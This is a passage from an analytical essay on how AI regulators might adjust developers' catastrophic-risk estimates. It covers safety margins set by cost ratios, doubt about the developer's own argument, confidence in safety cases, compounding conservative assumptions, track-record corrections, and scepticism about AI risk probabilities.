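For a yes-or-no decision, this matches the rule for approving medicines. At a ratio of nine, the regulator should hold a model back if there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that its risk exceeds the limit.

A bias correction of 2 raised the hypothetical developer's risk estimate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500, and the true risk could be five times higher or lower than this corrected estimate. The table below assumes a 90% chance that the true risk lies in that range. It also assumes that the uncertainty is log-normal (the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve), so the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. The limit is 1 in 1,000.

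| Cost of underestimating ÷ cost of overestimating | Percentile | Safety margin (factor) | Adjusted risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 1 | 1 in 2,500 | Pass |
| 3 | 75th | 1.9 | 1 in 1,290 | Pass |
| 9 | 90th | 3.5 | 1 in 710 | Fail |
| 19 | 95th | 5 | 1 in 500 | Fail |
| 999 | 99.9th | 21 | 1 in 120 | Fail |

The verdict changes when underestimating a risk is about 4.7 times as harmful as overestimating it. The adjustment should grow much more slowly than this ratio, so a regulator can't justify multiplying a risk estimate by 1,000 merely because a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay.

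Better evidence reduces the margin even if the costs stay the same. If the developer's new tests narrow the range from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2, the 90th percentile is only 1.7 times the central estimate. The adjusted risk is then about 1 in 1,460, and the model passes.

### Counting the cost of caution

Suppose that wrongly approving the model would cause $9 billion in expected harm, and that wrongly holding it back for six months would cost $1 billion in lost benefits, such as earlier fixes for security flaws. The ratio is 9, so the model fails. But if some customers use a less careful developer's model during those six months, causing another $1 billion in expected harm, the ratio falls to 4.5. The regulator should then use about the 82nd percentile, which gives an adjusted risk of about 1 in 1,030, and the model just passes.

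A developer's lost sales should mostly not count, because other companies gain most of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, points out that a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while society gets the benefit. A developer would therefore tend to choose too low a ratio, which is a good reason for the regulator to choose it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a GovAI paper, also regards regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much.

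The argument about less careful competitors also needs evidence, since every developer can make it about the others. It is weak if the adjustment applies to every model sold in the market, but stronger if customers can download a comparable model from abroad.

A regulator can also set a stricter default if it reviews appeals quickly. If a review takes two weeks instead of six months, and the lost benefits shrink in proportion, the $1 billion falls to about $77 million. The ratio then rises to 117, which justifies using the 99th percentile.

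### Doubt about the argument itself

A developer's stated range covers only the uncertainties it has thought of. Its whole argument may also be wrong, for instance because nobody considered a particular kind of attack. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much this can matter. They imagined an expert who believes that a system's probability of failure is below y, has a doubt of x about that claim, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the claim is right, and the system is certain to fail if the claim is wrong:

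worst-case risk = (1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

If the expert is 99% confident in a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000, the result is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so a claim of 1 in a billion with the same confidence would also give about 1 in 100. To be sure the risk is no higher than 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000.

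In the early 1990s, British regulators faced a similar problem with the software meant to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. Later tests supported that claim with high confidence. The regulators relied on a claim ten times weaker rather than multiplying a risk by 10 and rejecting the plant.

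Bishop and colleagues consider the formula too conservative to be useful when it rests on an expert's opinion alone. Successful tests improve the result quickly. If the expert starts with 99% confidence in a claimed failure probability of 1 in 2,000, the worst case is about 1 in 95. After 50 tests without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,750, because a system certain to fail would have failed the first test. An AI developer could test a safeguard this way, but the tests must resemble real use and testers must notice every failure. Years without a catastrophe are also evidence that one is not nearly certain, but that record comes from earlier models, and a more capable model may fail where they did not.

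Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a less extreme assumption about what happens if an argument is wrong:

risk = chance that the argument is sound × risk if it is sound + chance that it is flawed × risk if it is flawed

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall risk estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals receive. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in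 which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

For the hypothetical developer, a 5% chance of a flawed argument and a 1 in 100 risk if it is flawed would give

0.95 × 1 in 5,000 + 0.05 × 1 in 100 ≈ 1 in 1,450

The model still passes, but it would fail if the chance of a flaw were 10%. Both inputs are guesses, so the result is useful mainly for showing what form the adjustment should take. The second term adds 1 in 2,000 whatever the developer reports. If a developer claimed a risk of 1 in 5 million, the adjusted risk would still be about 1 in 2,000, whereas multiplying the claim by 10 would give only 1 in 500,000. Doubt about arguments is therefore a reason to add a margin or set a floor, and under either one a developer would gain little by reporting an implausibly low figure.

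When the reported risk is tiny, uncertainty about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For moderate probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that this uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is lower than reported.

A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If the developer supplies another argument that the risk is 1 in 5,000, also with a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the adjusted risk falls to about 1 in 4,450. The regulator would have to check that the two arguments are independent, because two sets of tests by the same team with the same tools could share a mistake.

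### Measuring confidence in an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify how much confidence a regulator should have in a safety case. It examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. That requires monitors to notice the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the company to shut the model down within one more day.

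For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the evidence for these steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. They also assigned probabilities to four supporting assumptions, including that the steps together are enough. Multiplying all seven gave an overall confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave 0. To reach 0.95 by either method, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 0.993.

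Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, even 95% confidence would leave a worst-case risk of at least 1 in 20. But the scores are low partly because the method assumes that the parts of a safety case are independent and must all hold, so adding another uncertain claim always lowers the total. A thorough safety case can therefore score worse than a careless one that leaves its assumptions unstated. A regulator that set its adjustment by this score would encourage developers to write shorter arguments. Barrett and colleagues found the exercise more useful for showing which doubts to investigate first.

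### How caution compounds

Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that prudent assumptions about chemicals multiply into an extreme total. An assessor might estimate the risk of an AI-enabled attack by multiplying four factors: how often people attempt one, how much the model helps, how often safeguards fail, and how much harm follows. Suppose each factor has a log-normal uncertainty and a 5% chance of being more than five times its central estimate. Setting every factor at its 95th percentile would then multiply the central estimate of the total by 5⁴, or 625.

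If the factors are independent, they are very unlikely to all be that high. On a log scale, the spread of the total is √4, or 2, times the spread of one factor, so the 95th percentile of the total is only 5², or 25, times the central estimate. The assessor's figure is at about the 99.95th percentile. By the cost rule, the 95th percentile suits a regulator that considers underestimates 19 times as bad as overestimates. The 99.95th suits one that considers them about 2,000 times as bad, a judgment the assessor never made.

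Independence is a strong assumption for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current risk models assume independence, though the assumption can rarely be justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5 on a log scale, the 95th percentile of the total is about 160 times the central estimate. If the factors are perfectly correlated, it is 625 times the central estimate, and the assessor was right. Estimating the correlations is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from six with four factors to 45 with ten.

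A regulator can avoid most of the problem by asking for a realistic range for each factor and adding one margin at the end. Jackson and colleagues take this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Assessors start from historical data on attacks, ask experts how much a given test score would change each factor, and run a simulation to obtain a range for the yearly damage. The regulator could then set its margin by choosing a percentile of that range. The result still depends on how accurate the experts' ranges are.

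### Learning from a track record

A bias correction should change as reviewers check more of a developer's claims. Suppose a regulator starts with a factor of 2. Reviewers then check four claims and find that the developer understated the risk by an average of 1.26 times. If the regulator trusts its starting factor exactly as much as it trusts one review, which means that both have equal variance on a log scale, the new factor is the geometric mean of all five:

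(2 × 1.26⁴)^(1/5) ≈ 1.4

After only one such review, the factor would have been about 1.6. If the four reviews had found no bias, it would have fallen to 1.15. A regulator that gave its starting factor as much weight as four reviews would still have a factor of 1.6 after all four.

The calculation assumes that an old review is as informative as a new one, which is doubtful when the models keep changing. If the latest review gets full weight and each earlier one gets half the weight of the one after it, four reviews bring the factor down to about 1.5. It never falls much below that, however many reviews the developer passes, because their combined weight is always less than that of two new reviews. This prevents a developer from building a good record on weak models and relying on it for a much stronger one. The drawback is that a consistently accurate developer never earns full credit.

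### What AI lacks

METR's reviews don't contain the ratios this calculation needs, because METR mostly judged ratings in words. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards accept verbal ratings as well as numbers, so this practice is normal. But nobody can say whether moving a rating from "very low" to "low" corrects the estimate by a factor of 2 or 20.

Capability can be measured numerically, but the measurements are noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and her forecast looked much too low. But the 95% range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If every check on a developer were this noisy, it would take about 30 independent checks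 to distinguish an average understatement by a factor of 1.26 from chance. Checks that used the same set of tasks would share some errors, so even 30 might not be enough.

Because there is no usable record of catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a risk model separately and checking how much the result changes when an uncertain input changes.

Existing models of AI risk may also leave out much of the danger, because assessors can examine only a few scenarios. Several participants in the workshop therefore considered current estimates lower bounds, whereas a regulator enforcing a limit may need an upper bound. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that many possible harms from AI haven't been imagined yet, so analysts can't even list the events that need probabilities. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and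 that insurers estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

The US government offers a partial precedent by asking insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It asks them how much the attack would cost but not how likely it is, and for AI, likelihood is the harder of the two to estimate.

Raman and colleagues found that developers' frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that this is because risk thresholds, though better in principle, are harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

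A regulator can still weigh the harm of a missed crossing against that of a false alarm when it sets a capability threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. On a log scale, this implies roughly a 40% chance that the true pace was at least 2. A regulator using this index should therefore treat a threshold of 2 as crossed if it considers a missed crossing more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. It does not need to estimate the chance of catastrophe to make this decision. But it would not know how much the risk rises when a model crosses the threshold, so it could not tell how much its margin had reduced that risk.

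### Are the probabilities worth adjusting?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, challenges the use of such figures altogether. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from data on similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids with physics and records of smaller impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has neither a suitable reference class nor a reliable theory. That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

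Those estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median professional forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion, even though they were paid for persuading others.

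A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates any risks smaller than that, sometimes enormously. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A regulator that kept multiplying small risk estimates by 10 could be just as wrong, and it could take just as long for anyone to notice.

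The 2026 survey of 272 experts partly supports this scepticism. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current practice continued. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. If the 18 risks were independent, these figures would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes in about five years. The risks surely overlap, but a regulator would have to know how much before it could use the figures.

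The usual reply is that a regulator makes a judgement about probability even if it doesn't state one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Approving a model worth $500 million whose failure could cost $1 trillion makes sense only if the risk of that failure is below 1 in 2,000. A regulator that names no figure still acts as if the risk is below that threshold when it approves the model, and above it when it refuses.

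This reply shows that every decision contains a default, but it gives no reason to think 1 in 2,000 is a better guess than 1 in 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor would settle the matter by placing the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict AI, because they think the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay objected that the risk could also be high, so policies should help in that case too.

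Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about forecasts of extinction and proposals to restrict AI development in general. Their case is weaker when a company asks a regulator to accept its claim about its own product. If nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, the developer can't justify 1 in 5,000 either, and the regulator has no reason to treat that figure as the starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of nearer, more measurable events, such as scores on capability tests, because forecasters can build a track record on those.
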